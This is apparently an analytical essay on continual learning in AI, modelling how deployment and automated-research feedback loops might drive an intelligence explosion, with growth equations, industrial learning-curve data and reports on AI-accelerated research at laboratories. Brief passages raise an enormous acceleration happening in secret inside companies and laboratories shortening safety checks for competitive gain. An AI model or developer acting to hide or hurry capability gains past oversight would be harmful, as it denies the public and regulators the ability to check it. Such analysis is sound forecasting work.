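Continual Learning Bench, from June 2026, measures what an agent gains from its own earlier work. In each of six areas, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker, the agent works through a series of problems with a hidden pattern to discover. Asawa and colleagues run the same system on each problem with and without memory of the earlier ones, and the difference in score is its gain. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with deliberately obscure names, in which some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It scores higher if it uses fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the agent learned is now wrong.

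The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in the context window, gained 25.4 per cent of the improvement available. Special memory systems mostly did worse. ACE, which keeps a playbook of advice, gained 8.6 per cent and cost the most to run. An exception was Mem0, which retrieves selected memories and matched the full history when both used GPT-5.4, at about 20 per cent. The best system learned clearly in sales forecasting and in mapping radio signals, but hardly at all in poker, in work on a codebase or in studies of disease.

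Some systems seemed to learn only while conditions stayed the same. After a change such as the new table names, ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history did little better on the next problem than they would have with no memory. These changes are the closest the benchmark comes to testing a related job. It doesn't test whether systems keep old skills, and Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes the weights. Each series has only tens of problems, and a single agent works through them.

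*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) uses more realistic work. It contains 120 tasks collected from over 50 professionals, and each task has five linked assignments that an agent must pass in order. In one task, a chip team is using an old version of a processor design. The agent finds which later bug fixes affect it, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, gets the result through a security review and writes up the known errors for customers. The agent can keep notes and skill files from one task to the next, but its weights do not change.

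Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, did best of 17 combinations of model and agent software. It passed 42.2 per cent of the 600 assignments with one try at each, and 47.7 per cent when it got feedback and a second try after a failure. It finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. The agent software also made a large difference. Averaged over the same six models, with a second try allowed, the pass rate was 28.2 per cent with one agent program and 16.8 per cent with another.

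These scores reflect the difficulty of the work more than learning. An assignment has about 27 requirements on average, and the agent must meet all of them to pass. An agent with an independent 97 per cent chance of meeting each one would pass only 44 per cent of assignments. The grading model also disagreed with human graders on about 3 per cent of individual requirements, so it may have failed some good work.

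The gain from a second chance also doesn't measure lasting learning, because the agent is correcting the same piece of work. With one try at each, the typical system passed 50 per cent of the second assignments it reached and 75 per cent of the fifth. This rise doesn't necessarily show learning because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, only the tasks an agent handles well get that far. They say that a comparison with memory wiped before each task would measure what agents carry over between tasks, but they did not run one. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) includes such a comparison. Its agents work through 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields, both in sequence and independently, and may write skills for later use.

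Neither the Bench nor the Exam gives many copies different work and then combines what they learned, but both could be adapted to do so. For example, a hundred copies could each take different tasks from the Exam, and a fresh copy with the merged weights could try the rest. Researchers would need to compare its score with that of a copy that had only the notes.

### What the laboratories have announced

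Anthropic's staff have made the most confident predictions. According to Transformer, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning would be easier than it seems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026, but he did not say in that forecast what would count as a solution.

Google's Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory network to a frozen main model. The small network updates its weights as it reads, when the input is surprising. Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, gives a model some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly, so that new information does not immediately overwrite old. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard models on several benchmarks. But it has at most 1.3 billion weights, and the roboticist Chris Paxton thought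 it was far from useful for anything beyond toy tasks.

Ali Behrouz, lead author of the work on Nested Learning, doubted it would be enough for continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea wasn't new and probably only makes a model forget a little less. He also objected that people still have to prepare the training data, whereas a real learner would have to collect its own from new experiences and work out what problem it was solving. Even if Nested Learning succeeded completely, what the copies learned would still have to be merged, because each user's copy would end up with a different memory network.

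Other products keep lessons mostly as text. Zhao and colleagues describe Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as agents that save memories and skills under set rules, with some freedom to choose what to keep. In the test above, these products would belong with the notes-only version. OpenAI has trained shared weights on users' ratings, most visibly in the GPT-4o update it had to withdraw, but as part of occasional large releases. Jain wrote in September 2025 that most companies still trained on fixed data or on work by paid labellers, and gave users a new model only every few months.

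## How fast the deployment loop could run

Nobody has yet run the whole deployment loop with a general model, so any estimate of its speed has to come from a calculation. A simple one tracks three quantities, each equal to 1 on the day the loop starts:

- E is the useful experience that the model has absorbed, including its basic training.
- C is its capability, which here means the amount of useful work one copy completes in an hour.
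- N is the number of copies at work.

Two exponents connect them:

C = E^b

N = C^g

The exponent b measures how much the model gains from experience. With b = 0.3, 10 per cent more experience makes the model about 3 per cent better. The exponent g measures how strongly use responds to quality. With g = 2, a model that is 10 per cent better gets 21 per cent more copies.

If every copy gathers experience at the same rate, the total grows in proportion to the number of copies:

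dE/dt = N = E^(bg)

Here dE/dt is the rate at which experience accumulates, and the last step comes from substituting the first formula into the second. The unit of time is how long the starting copies would take to gather as much useful experience as the model began with. Suppose this is a year, though the results depend heavily on this assumption.

The product bg decides the shape of the growth. The table shows E, the model's total experience, for three values.

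| bg | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 9 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 13 | 3,125 |

When bg is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, because each doubling of experience takes longer than the one before. At exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity after 1/(bg − 1) years, which is five years when bg is 1.2. The three paths hardly differ in the first year, so early results would be a poor guide to which one the loop was on.

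With b = 0.3, g has to exceed 3.3 for the loop to run away. A model that was 10 per cent better would have to attract about 37 per cent more copies, and so would the next 10 per cent improvement. If the supply of computing power fixes N instead, experience grows by the same amount every year. Doubling C takes about ten times the experience, so the first doubling takes the starting copies nine years and the next takes more than ninety years.

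Any single score for capability is partly arbitrary. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks linear in Elo points, the usual rating, but exponential in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. This is less of a problem here because bg can stay the same when the score changes. For example, scoring capability by the square of C would double b and halve g.

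### Learning by doing

Economists have long used formulas like C = E^b. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build an airframe fell with the cube root of the number already built, so the eighth took half as many hours as the first. Output per hour therefore rose as E^(1/3), which makes b one-third.

Arrow's *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962) turned this into a theory of growth. Earlier growth models had treated technology as improving with time. Geanakoplos reports in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* that Arrow called such trend projections "a confession of ignorance" and looked for the cause in production itself. Arrow also concluded from psychologists' work on learning that people learn by solving new problems, and that repeating old ones teaches them little. So E has to count useful experience instead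 of hours. If copies repeated each other's work so much that useful experience grew only as the square root of the hours worked, b would be 0.15 per hour instead of 0.3, and g would have to exceed 6.7.

In December 2025, Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that he wouldn't be surprised if continual learning led to a power law in the number of instances deployed, meaning a relation with a fixed exponent, like the ones above.

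Nobody has measured b for a general model that learns on the job, so the only figures come from other industries, and they vary a lot. Our World in Data estimates that the price of solar panels falls 20 per cent with each doubling of the number installed, which gives b = 0.32. But a simple comparison of costs with experience can mislead, because cheaper products sell better, so low costs raise production as well as the other way round. This would be a serious problem in the deployment loop, since the scenario assumes that better models get more use.

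*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) avoids this problem by studying American military production in the Second World War. Military needs set demand, so a cheaper tank did not lead to more orders in the usual way. Production also rose and then fell, which helps separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. Ford's output of one armoured car model peaked in September 1943 and dropped sharply the next spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

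They found that experience lowered costs but explained only about half of the fall on average. The rest came from a steady trend over time, which would include better machinery and ideas from elsewhere. For labour on ships, aircraft and vehicles, b was 0.25 without accounting for this trend and 0.22 after accounting for it. b was much lower for the full cost of more than 500 products.

| Evidence | b | Experience needed to double C | g needed for the loop to run away |
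|---|---|---|---|
| Wright, labour per airframe | 0.33 | 8 times | 3 |
| Our World in Data, price of solar panels | 0.32 | 8.6 times | 3.1 |
| Lafond and colleagues, labour per ship, aircraft or vehicle | 0.217 | 24 times | 4.6 |
| Lafond and colleagues, military contract prices | 0.106 | about 700 times | 9.4 |
| Lafond and colleagues, cost of more than 500 products | 0.055 | about 300,000 times | 18 |

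The figure of 0.3 is therefore near the top of this range. The merged model's b might be higher than any factory's, because a factory learns to make one product more cheaply, while the model would learn many jobs and could study every copy's records instead of relying on what workers tell one another. It might also be lower, because a model that already knows bookkeeping has less left to learn from invoices. The wartime products also differed widely, and Lafond and colleagues warn against applying an average to a particular product.

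Watching the loop run might not show how much of a model's progress comes from deployment. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested several formulas on 62 technologies by forecasting from early data and checking the forecasts against later data. Wright's law did best, but a plain exponential trend over time did nearly as well. The two are hard to tell apart when production grows exponentially, as it usually does. If a model's capability doubled every year while its use grew tenfold, a graph of one against the other would show a neat learning curve with b = 0.3, even if all the progress had come from research. A company could find out more by withholding the lessons of deployment from some copies, as in the test for pooling.

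Experience can also go out of date. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied a maker of commercial aircraft and found that the value of its past production experience faded over time. A copy's lessons would fade too, as software changes and firms rewrite their rules. Suppose that a third of the stock goes stale each year:

dE/dt = N − E/3

With a fixed number of copies, E then levels off at 3, where new lessons only replace old ones. With b = 0.3, the model would never become more than 39 per cent better than at the start.

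Arrow's idea also leaves out sudden advances. *Learning from 'Learning by Doing'* (Solow, 1997) combines continuous improvement through experience with separate innovations that arrive at random. Patel considers how far continuous improvement alone could go once a human-like learner exists, assuming no further innovations of this kind. The equations above also omit them.

### Cycle time

The equations also assume that every lesson helps every copy immediately. In practice, copies improve only when the company releases new weights. If each release made the model 10 per cent better no matter how often releases came, the cycle time would matter enormously. Four quarterly releases would make the model 1.46 times as good after a year (1.1⁴), while 52 weekly releases would make it 142 times as good (1.1⁵²).

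But a week contains only a thirteenth as much work as a quarter. Suppose b = 0.3 and the first quarter's lessons make the model 10 per cent better. Those lessons must have added 37 per cent to its experience, so one week's lessons would add about 2.9 per cent and improve its capability by only 0.9 per cent. The table shows the model's capability after a year, relative to the start, under three assumptions.

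| Assumption | Quarterly updates | Weekly updates | Daily updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every update adds 10 per cent | 1.46 | 142 | over 10¹⁵ |
| Gain depends on experience, copies fixed | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Gain depends on experience, bg = 1 | 1.46 | 1.56 | 1.56 |

With a fixed number of copies, splitting the same year of work into shorter cycles does not change the model's final performance. When better models lead to more copies being deployed, shorter cycles help because the extra copies start sooner, but going from weekly to daily updates adds less than one percentage point.

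Cycle time matters more when copies have to learn lessons in order. If a skill consists of 40 lessons, and each has to reach the weights before copies can practise the next, learning the skill would take ten years with quarterly updates and less than a year with weekly ones. Cycle time also matters more when bg is above 1, because each delay then holds back a process that is speeding up.

Ord's paper explains what happens in that case. He is writing about AI that builds its own successors, but his mathematics applies to any feedback loop that goes in rounds. In terms of capability, the deployment loop follows

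dC/dt = b × C^(1 + g − 1/b)

Economists commonly use an equation of this form for the growth of ideas, and models of AI research use the same kind of exponent. In such an equation, any exponent above 1 makes the growing quantity reach infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this result depends on treating the feedback as instantaneous. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite.

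Reaching infinity in a finite time requires rounds that shrink towards zero quickly enough. If each round took half as long as the last, starting with six months, three months and six weeks, infinitely many rounds would fit into one year. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

Each round of the deployment loop has a minimum length. Release checks take about a week if they include experts and a trial with a few customers, and the building firm hears about double payments only after five weeks. A loop with bg above 1 would therefore speed up for a while, but not without limit. Ord expects growth in an AI research loop to follow a similar path, accelerating as the rounds get shorter, then becoming a fast but steady exponential once they can't get any shorter, and finally reaching a plateau. He suggests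 that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times. For a deployment loop, that figure would be of little use without the amount of new experience in each round.

### How much more use a better model would get

The exponent g is harder to estimate than b, because it depends on customers. Suppose an hour of a copy's time costs a firm the same however good the copy is. If the copy becomes 10 per cent more productive, each finished job costs about 9 per cent less. Firms will buy more work, say C^e times as much as at the start, where e measures how strongly they respond to a lower price. Each copy now does C times as much, so

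copies needed = C^e / C = C^(e − 1)

and g equals e − 1. For g to exceed 3.3, e has to exceed 4.3, so a 9 per cent cut in price would have to raise the amount of work that firms buy by 51 per cent. If e is 1, a better model needs no more copies than a worse one, and if e is below 1 it needs fewer. The building firm gets about 60 invoices a day whatever it pays to process them, and a copy that works twice as fast will spend twice as long idle.

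This arithmetic leaves out jobs that firms don't yet give to AI. A hospital might refuse to let a copy draft discharge letters when one in 50 contains an error, but hand over all of them once the rate falls to one in 5,000. Near such a threshold, a modest improvement would bring in a whole occupation. The response to quality, g, is therefore probably low for long stretches and very high for short ones. Even a reliable model may spread slowly, because firms have to connect it to their records, train their staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

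There is little direct evidence about g. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart of how much computing the company's researchers use through coding agents. The median researcher used about $150 worth a day in early July 2026 and about $600 worth by late August. Willison's best guess is that employees had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that explains the fourfold rise, a g of 3.3 would imply that the new model was about 1.5 times as good as the old one. If it was only 20 per cent better, g would be 7.6.

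That is weak evidence. The chart counts dollars instead of copies, so a model that costs more per job would raise the line even if it did no extra work. The researchers may also have been trying out something new. They were heavy users of AI at a company with an unusual supply of it, and did not pay the bill. A surge within one laboratory does not show that each 10 per cent improvement would bring 37 per cent more copies across the economy.

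### What the chips allow

Customers can't use more copies than the chips can run. If demand already exceeds supply, a better model sells for a higher price but runs in the same number of copies, and g is close to zero until more chips arrive. The number of copies would then grow only as fast as chip capacity, which Epoch AI estimates grows about 3.4-fold a year. With b = 0.3, that growth alone would eventually make the model about 44 per cent better each year (3.4^0.3 ≈ 1.44). This improvement would be exponential, but it would come from the growth in chip supply, not from the loop, and would slow when that growth slowed.

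Money might close the loop again, because a model that does more work earns more, and its owner can buy more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include an economic loop of this sort, in which higher output pays for further research. In the deployment loop it would pay for more copies. Suppose the company spends all its revenue on chips and customers always pay the same for a unit of work. Revenue is proportional to N × C, so the number of copies grows at a percentage rate proportional to C. Working this through gives

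dE/dt proportional to E^(1 + b)

which runs away for any b above zero. That looks like a much easier condition to meet, but it depends on a constant price. As copies did more of the economy's work, the price of that work would fall. If firms respond to lower prices as before, the loop runs away only when e exceeds 1 + 1/b, which for b = 0.3 is again 4.3. Reinvestment therefore leaves the threshold where it was. The company also has to wait for someone to build the chips and the power stations to run them.

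The same chips have to do both the work and the learning. Suppose learning from an hour of a copy's work takes as much computing as running the copy for c hours. Then chips that could run a million copies can support only 1,000,000/(1 + c) copies that both work and learn. If c is 1, half the chips go to learning. If the copies practise on a thousand invented invoices for each real one, only about a thousandth of the chips are left for real work.

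Using more computing to learn from each hour of work could still be worthwhile. If the useful experience from an hour of work grew as the square root of the computing used to learn from it, the loop would run fastest with the chips divided equally between doing the work and learning from it. A company that sold all its capacity would therefore learn more slowly than one that held some back for learning, and it would have to give up revenue to learn faster.

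Greenblatt's caution to Patel that sample-efficient learning may take a lot of computation applies here. He puts a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations and a large training run at about 10²⁷, which gives a sense of how much computation is available. Over thirty years, the lifetime figure comes to about 10²² operations a year. If a model could learn a job from six months of experience with no more computation than a brain uses in that time, learning 1,000 occupations would take about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 0.5% of one large run.

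At a thousand times the brain's computation, they would take five large runs, which a big company could probably afford, and a broad intelligence explosion would still be possible. At a million times, they would take 5,000, which would rule out a broad explosion until chips became far more plentiful. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because no one has built a learner of this kind.

Chips, learning costs and sample efficiency mostly affect how fast the loop runs. If a better training method doubles the useful experience from each hour of work, the loop reaches every level of capability in half the time, but bg stays the same. A large enough change in speed would matter whether or not growth was accelerating.

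### Leads and early releases

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel argues that the returns to being ahead will accelerate once deployment becomes part of training, because the best model will get more users, who will give it harder work and more feedback, which will improve it further. This seems to conflict with his December 2025 forecast that competitors would copy each advance and prevent a runaway lead. Both can be true, because rivals can copy a learning method far more easily than they can obtain the logs of another company's deployed AIs.

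Under these equations, a company's proportional lead in experience widens only if bg is above 1. Suppose company A's model has twice as much experience as company B's, and both attract copies by the same formula. A then has 2^(bg) times as many copies as B, which is about 1.5 times as many if b = 0.3 and g = 2. A still gathers experience faster than B, but less than twice as fast, so B slowly catches up in proportion.

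That condition is much easier to meet between two rivals than across the whole economy, because customers can move from B to A without anyone buying more work. A small difference in quality might therefore shift a large share of the market. With g = 5, A would have 2.8 times as many copies and would pull away. One company's model could improve at an accelerating rate for a time, while the total experience of all the AI companies grew no faster than before. The effect would stop when the leader ran out of customers to win, so a company that began with a fifth of the market could grow at most fivefold this way.

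Patel also expects customers to become less likely to switch models. Someone can now start a software project with OpenAI's Codex and lose nothing by finishing it with Anthropic's Claude Code. If a model had spent months learning a firm's habits, replacing it would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one. He sees this as a source of profit for the leading laboratories. But it would also lower g, since firms would be less likely to leave the first company they settled with, even for a rival's better model.

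Laboratories can also get more experience from the copies they already have. Patel suggests that they may subsidise users who allow training on their sessions, especially for difficult and valuable work, or withhold their best models from firms that refuse. If the share of work a laboratory could learn from rose from a tenth to a half, its loop would run five times as fast with no extra copies. Customers with valuable secrets would have reason to refuse even a large discount, so the work a laboratory most wanted to learn from might be the hardest to get.

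Early release is another way to gain experience. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos only internally for four months. If a fleet of copies would double a model's starting experience in a year, four months of deployment would add a third, which would raise capability by 9 per cent when b = 0.3. A rival model that was 5 per cent worse but came out four months earlier would be about 4 per cent ahead when the better model was released.

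The real advantage would probably be smaller. A worse model attracts fewer users, the laboratory that waits still learns from its own staff's use, and some of the rival's customers would need weeks to put the model to work. A gain of a few per cent could still tempt a company to shorten its safety checks if it expected the gain to compound, which would happen only if bg was above 1.

### Slow, middle and fast cases

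These cases show how much the loop's speed depends on the assumptions. All of them assume a model that can learn on the job and whose lessons merge without loss. They also assume that research makes no further progress, that old lessons don't go stale, and that the starting copies need a year to gather as much experience as the model originally had.

In the slow case, b is 0.1, close to the figure for wartime contract prices, and the number of copies stays the same because new chips go to other uses. In the middle case, b is 0.3 and customers want more copies than the chips can run, so the number of copies grows 3.4-fold a year. In the fast case, b is 0.5, higher than any of the industrial figures above, and g is 3, so bg is 1.5. The company starts with a tenth of the copies it can run, and this limit also rises 3.4-fold a year.

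| Capability compared with the start | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 1.07 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| After 2 years | 1.12 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| After 3 years | 1.15 | 2.8 | 17 |

In the slow case, the gains would be hard to notice among other software improvements. In the middle case, a copy becomes nearly three times as productive in three years. That would change many industries, but the annual percentage gain rises only slightly each year and settles at 44 per cent. It comes more from the supply of chips than from feedback.

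Only the fast case accelerates on its own, and it does so for about 18 months. By then the model is four times as good and has over 60 times as many copies. It then reaches the limit of the chips, and its growth slows towards 84 per cent a year. If it started with a million copies, it would need about 60 million by that point, which might be feasible for a very large company. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI was 7 million copies in October 2025, but the range was wide and capacity has grown since.

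Cycle time matters most in the fast case. After two years, weekly updates would leave the model only slightly worse, but quarterly updates would leave it 4.2 times as good instead of 7.7. The middle case would barely change, except that each lesson would take longer to reach customers.

A capability of 17 means that a copy gets as much done in an hour as it did in 17 hours at the start. It doesn't mean that the model can do tasks it couldn't do before. A copy that handles invoices 17 times as fast may still be no better at spotting a new kind of fraud.

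The assumed starting stock of experience matters more than any of these differences. If the starting copies needed ten years, instead of one, to gather as much useful experience as the model already had, then after three years the slow case would give 1.03, the middle case 1.5 and the fast case 1.2. The fast case falls below the middle one because it depends on its own feedback for more copies, and that feedback has hardly begun, while the middle case gets more chips regardless.

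Counting tokens gives a very rough idea of which figure is more realistic. A million copies that each produce 35 tokens a second would write about 1,100 trillion tokens a year, 11 times as many as a model trained on 100 trillion had seen. The model could learn as much from this output as from its original training text in one year if one token in eleven were as useful as a token of that text, and in ten years if one in 110 were. Logs of real work could be more useful than that, since the internet contains so few of them. However, much of the output would repeat what other copies had written, and customers might let the company learn from only a tenth of it, which alone would turn one year into ten.

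## Comparing the deployment loop with a research-only loop

In the deployment loop, a better model learns faster only if customers put more copies of it to work. In a research-only loop, AI systems do research on AI, which doesn't require customers. Their discoveries let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which make the next discoveries. The two loops are rival explanations of how an intelligence explosion might start, but they could also strengthen each other, because the deployment loop needs a model that learns well from experience, and research would have to produce it.

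### Why research could speed itself up

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts when AI can do every part of AI research and assumes that the number of chips stays fixed from then on. It illustrates the loop with an imaginary laboratory whose chips can at first run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If instead the second doubling takes 3 papers and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the first three doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and in theory progress becomes infinite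 after eight months.

Forethought sums up the difference in one number, r, which is how many times the software doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each new doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, but the laboratory has twice as many researchers to do it, so

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r − 1)

The first hypothetical lab has an r of about 0.63 and the second about 1.7. The table shows how long progress would take for several values of r, assuming the first doubling takes a month and r stays constant.

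| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to 32 times better software | Time to 1,000 times better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 2.6 years | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 35 per cent longer | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 18 per cent shorter | 3.5 months | 4.8 months |
| 2 | 29 per cent shorter | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |

Even a loop that fizzles out could bring a year of very fast progress, as the second row shows.

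The research loop grows in the same way as the deployment loop, with r in place of bg, so it accelerates whenever r is above 1. This condition is easier to meet. Industrial evidence suggested that b was at most about 0.3, so for the deployment loop to accelerate, customers would have had to respond to each 10 per cent improvement by using at least 37 per cent more copies. In the research loop, software that is 10 per cent better does 10 per cent more research on the same chips, without customers having to buy anything.

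Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software by comparing how fast the algorithms improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. Its central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best way to allocate resources) and 1.6 for reducing the data that game-playing programs need. Forethought argues that such figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's basic training, and that counting each of these could as much as double r. Its best guess for AI software is therefore between 1 and 4.

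All of those estimates come from years when researchers' computing power was also growing. Researchers test their ideas by training models, so a laboratory with ten times as many researchers and the same chips has a tenth as much computing power per researcher. Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for this reason. That range covers every row of the table, from a thousandfold improvement in 3.3 months to one in 85 years.

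Forethought gives some reasons for optimism about experiments. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could also catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop hopeless experiments early. But some algorithms work well only at a scale nobody has tried, and a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would run out of new scales to try. Forethought conceded in September 2026 that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training used a constant amount of computing power. That would halve r, which Forethought thinks could well prevent a software intelligence explosion.

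Training time is the other limit. The largest models train for months, and a laboratory can't use a model to do research until its training ends. Forethought replies that the laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, the laboratory could follow a two-month run with one that trains a model ten times as large in a third of the time. Later runs could be shorter still. But Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycles can keep shrinking like this without limit. In the bottom row of the table, the thousandfold improvement takes 3.3 months, which is enough time for only one full two-month run. Most of the progress would therefore have to come from fine-tuning and better surrounding software.

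### What the laboratories' measurements show

AI does not yet do all of AI research, but laboratories use it heavily, so economists can ask whether its help is strong enough to keep speeding up progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even if the number of human researchers and chips stays the same. It happens when

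r × (extra research from better models) × (better models from better algorithms) > 1

They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research resources both seem to have grown about threefold a year. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. This makes the third factor 6.5 on their scale. The middle factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index must make research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

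Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded, whereas the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is probably too high, but they expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

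The comparison depends heavily on r. If r is 0.5, the bottom of Forethought's range, each point would have to add 31 per cent to research productivity. If r is 2, the top of the range, each point would have to add only 8 per cent, so the estimated 9 per cent would be enough. In a July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, two of the co-authors call the calibration very loose. They say the least certain link is how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as models improve, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

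The best outside assessment of a single laboratory's progress appeared in November 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, based on the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the gain to using AI in research, and ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation.

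A doubling of speed is not yet evidence that the loop sustains itself. Better tools could double the pace of research once and leave it there, and Anthropic's resources also kept growing, whereas the economists' definition requires holding them fixed. A second doubling in a shorter time would be much stronger evidence. METR also warned that the company's index measures tasks that are easy to check, which might exaggerate the improvement, and that the earlier period might have been unusually slow. Anthropic censored most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

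Other measurements describe how much work AI does, which is a poor guide to the speed of research. Campbell (2026) reports Anthropic's own September figure, that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work. OpenAI wrote the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that OpenAI's agents do 3.1 days of work for every human workday, but notes that this measures how much work the company hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

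Handing work to AI can move the delay to another step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the share of total time that part takes. If writing code takes half of a project's time, making it instant can at most double the project's speed.

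METR has also tested agents working alone, using a contest in which programmers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. Six AI models then started from an already highly optimised version, each with up to $10,000 to spend, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4 per cent. The Decoder concludes that agents have made only small contributions so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that soon picks the apples within its reach, leaving the rest for people or a taller robot.

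### The two loops side by side

| | Research-only loop | Deployment loop |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | Short for a small experiment, months for a large model trained from scratch | Hours for a narrow product such as Cursor's, a week or more for a general model with full checks |
| Feedback | Quick and repeatable, but from tests that may not match real work | Real results, but often late, unscored or biased towards what people like to hear |
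| Outside parties | Suppliers of chips and power | Customers, their staff, regulators and the same suppliers |
| Skills gained | Mostly research, programming and mathematics | Those of any job that copies do |
| What the public can see | Little before a release | New versions, prices and changes at work, but not the companies' logs |

The deployment loop can have a shorter cycle than the research-only loop, but each cycle usually changes less. A weekly merge adds lessons to a model without making it learn more efficiently. A research result can improve the learning method, so that the model learns more from every later hour of experience and a company needs fewer copies to learn a job.

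Research has better feedback because a laboratory can run the same experiment many times and change one thing at a time, which the building firm can't do with its invoices. But when a score comes back quickly, it is also easy to optimize for the score itself. The METR review shows this problem, because Anthropic's index consists of the kind of task on which AI improves fastest.

Both loops need chips, which in turn need electricity and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In principle, such opposition hinders the research loop less, because that loop is supposed to accelerate with the chips it already has. The deployment loop needs more chips for every extra copy. It also needs consent from customers, who may not want a shared model to learn from their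 work.

The two loops probably differ most in the breadth of the capabilities they improve. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help with the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into the research loop, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while the economy barely changed. They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It might solve famous problems in mathematics and transform software while progress stayed slow in work that is harder to check. A model from a research-only loop might design a better chip scheduler but still make routine business errors, such as paying a supplier twice.

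Outsiders would also find a research-only loop harder to notice. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop held in July 2025 with researchers, officials and staff from AI companies. Participants disagreed about whether AI progress would accelerate or level off, but broadly agreed that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to act outside them. What the public knows about automated research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the censoring of METR's report partly on safety grounds, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster.

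### Whether a laboratory can do without the economy

A research loop that improved only research would be important, but it would not teach AI to run a hospital ward. Reed and Forethought mainly disagree about whether broad skill would follow quickly.

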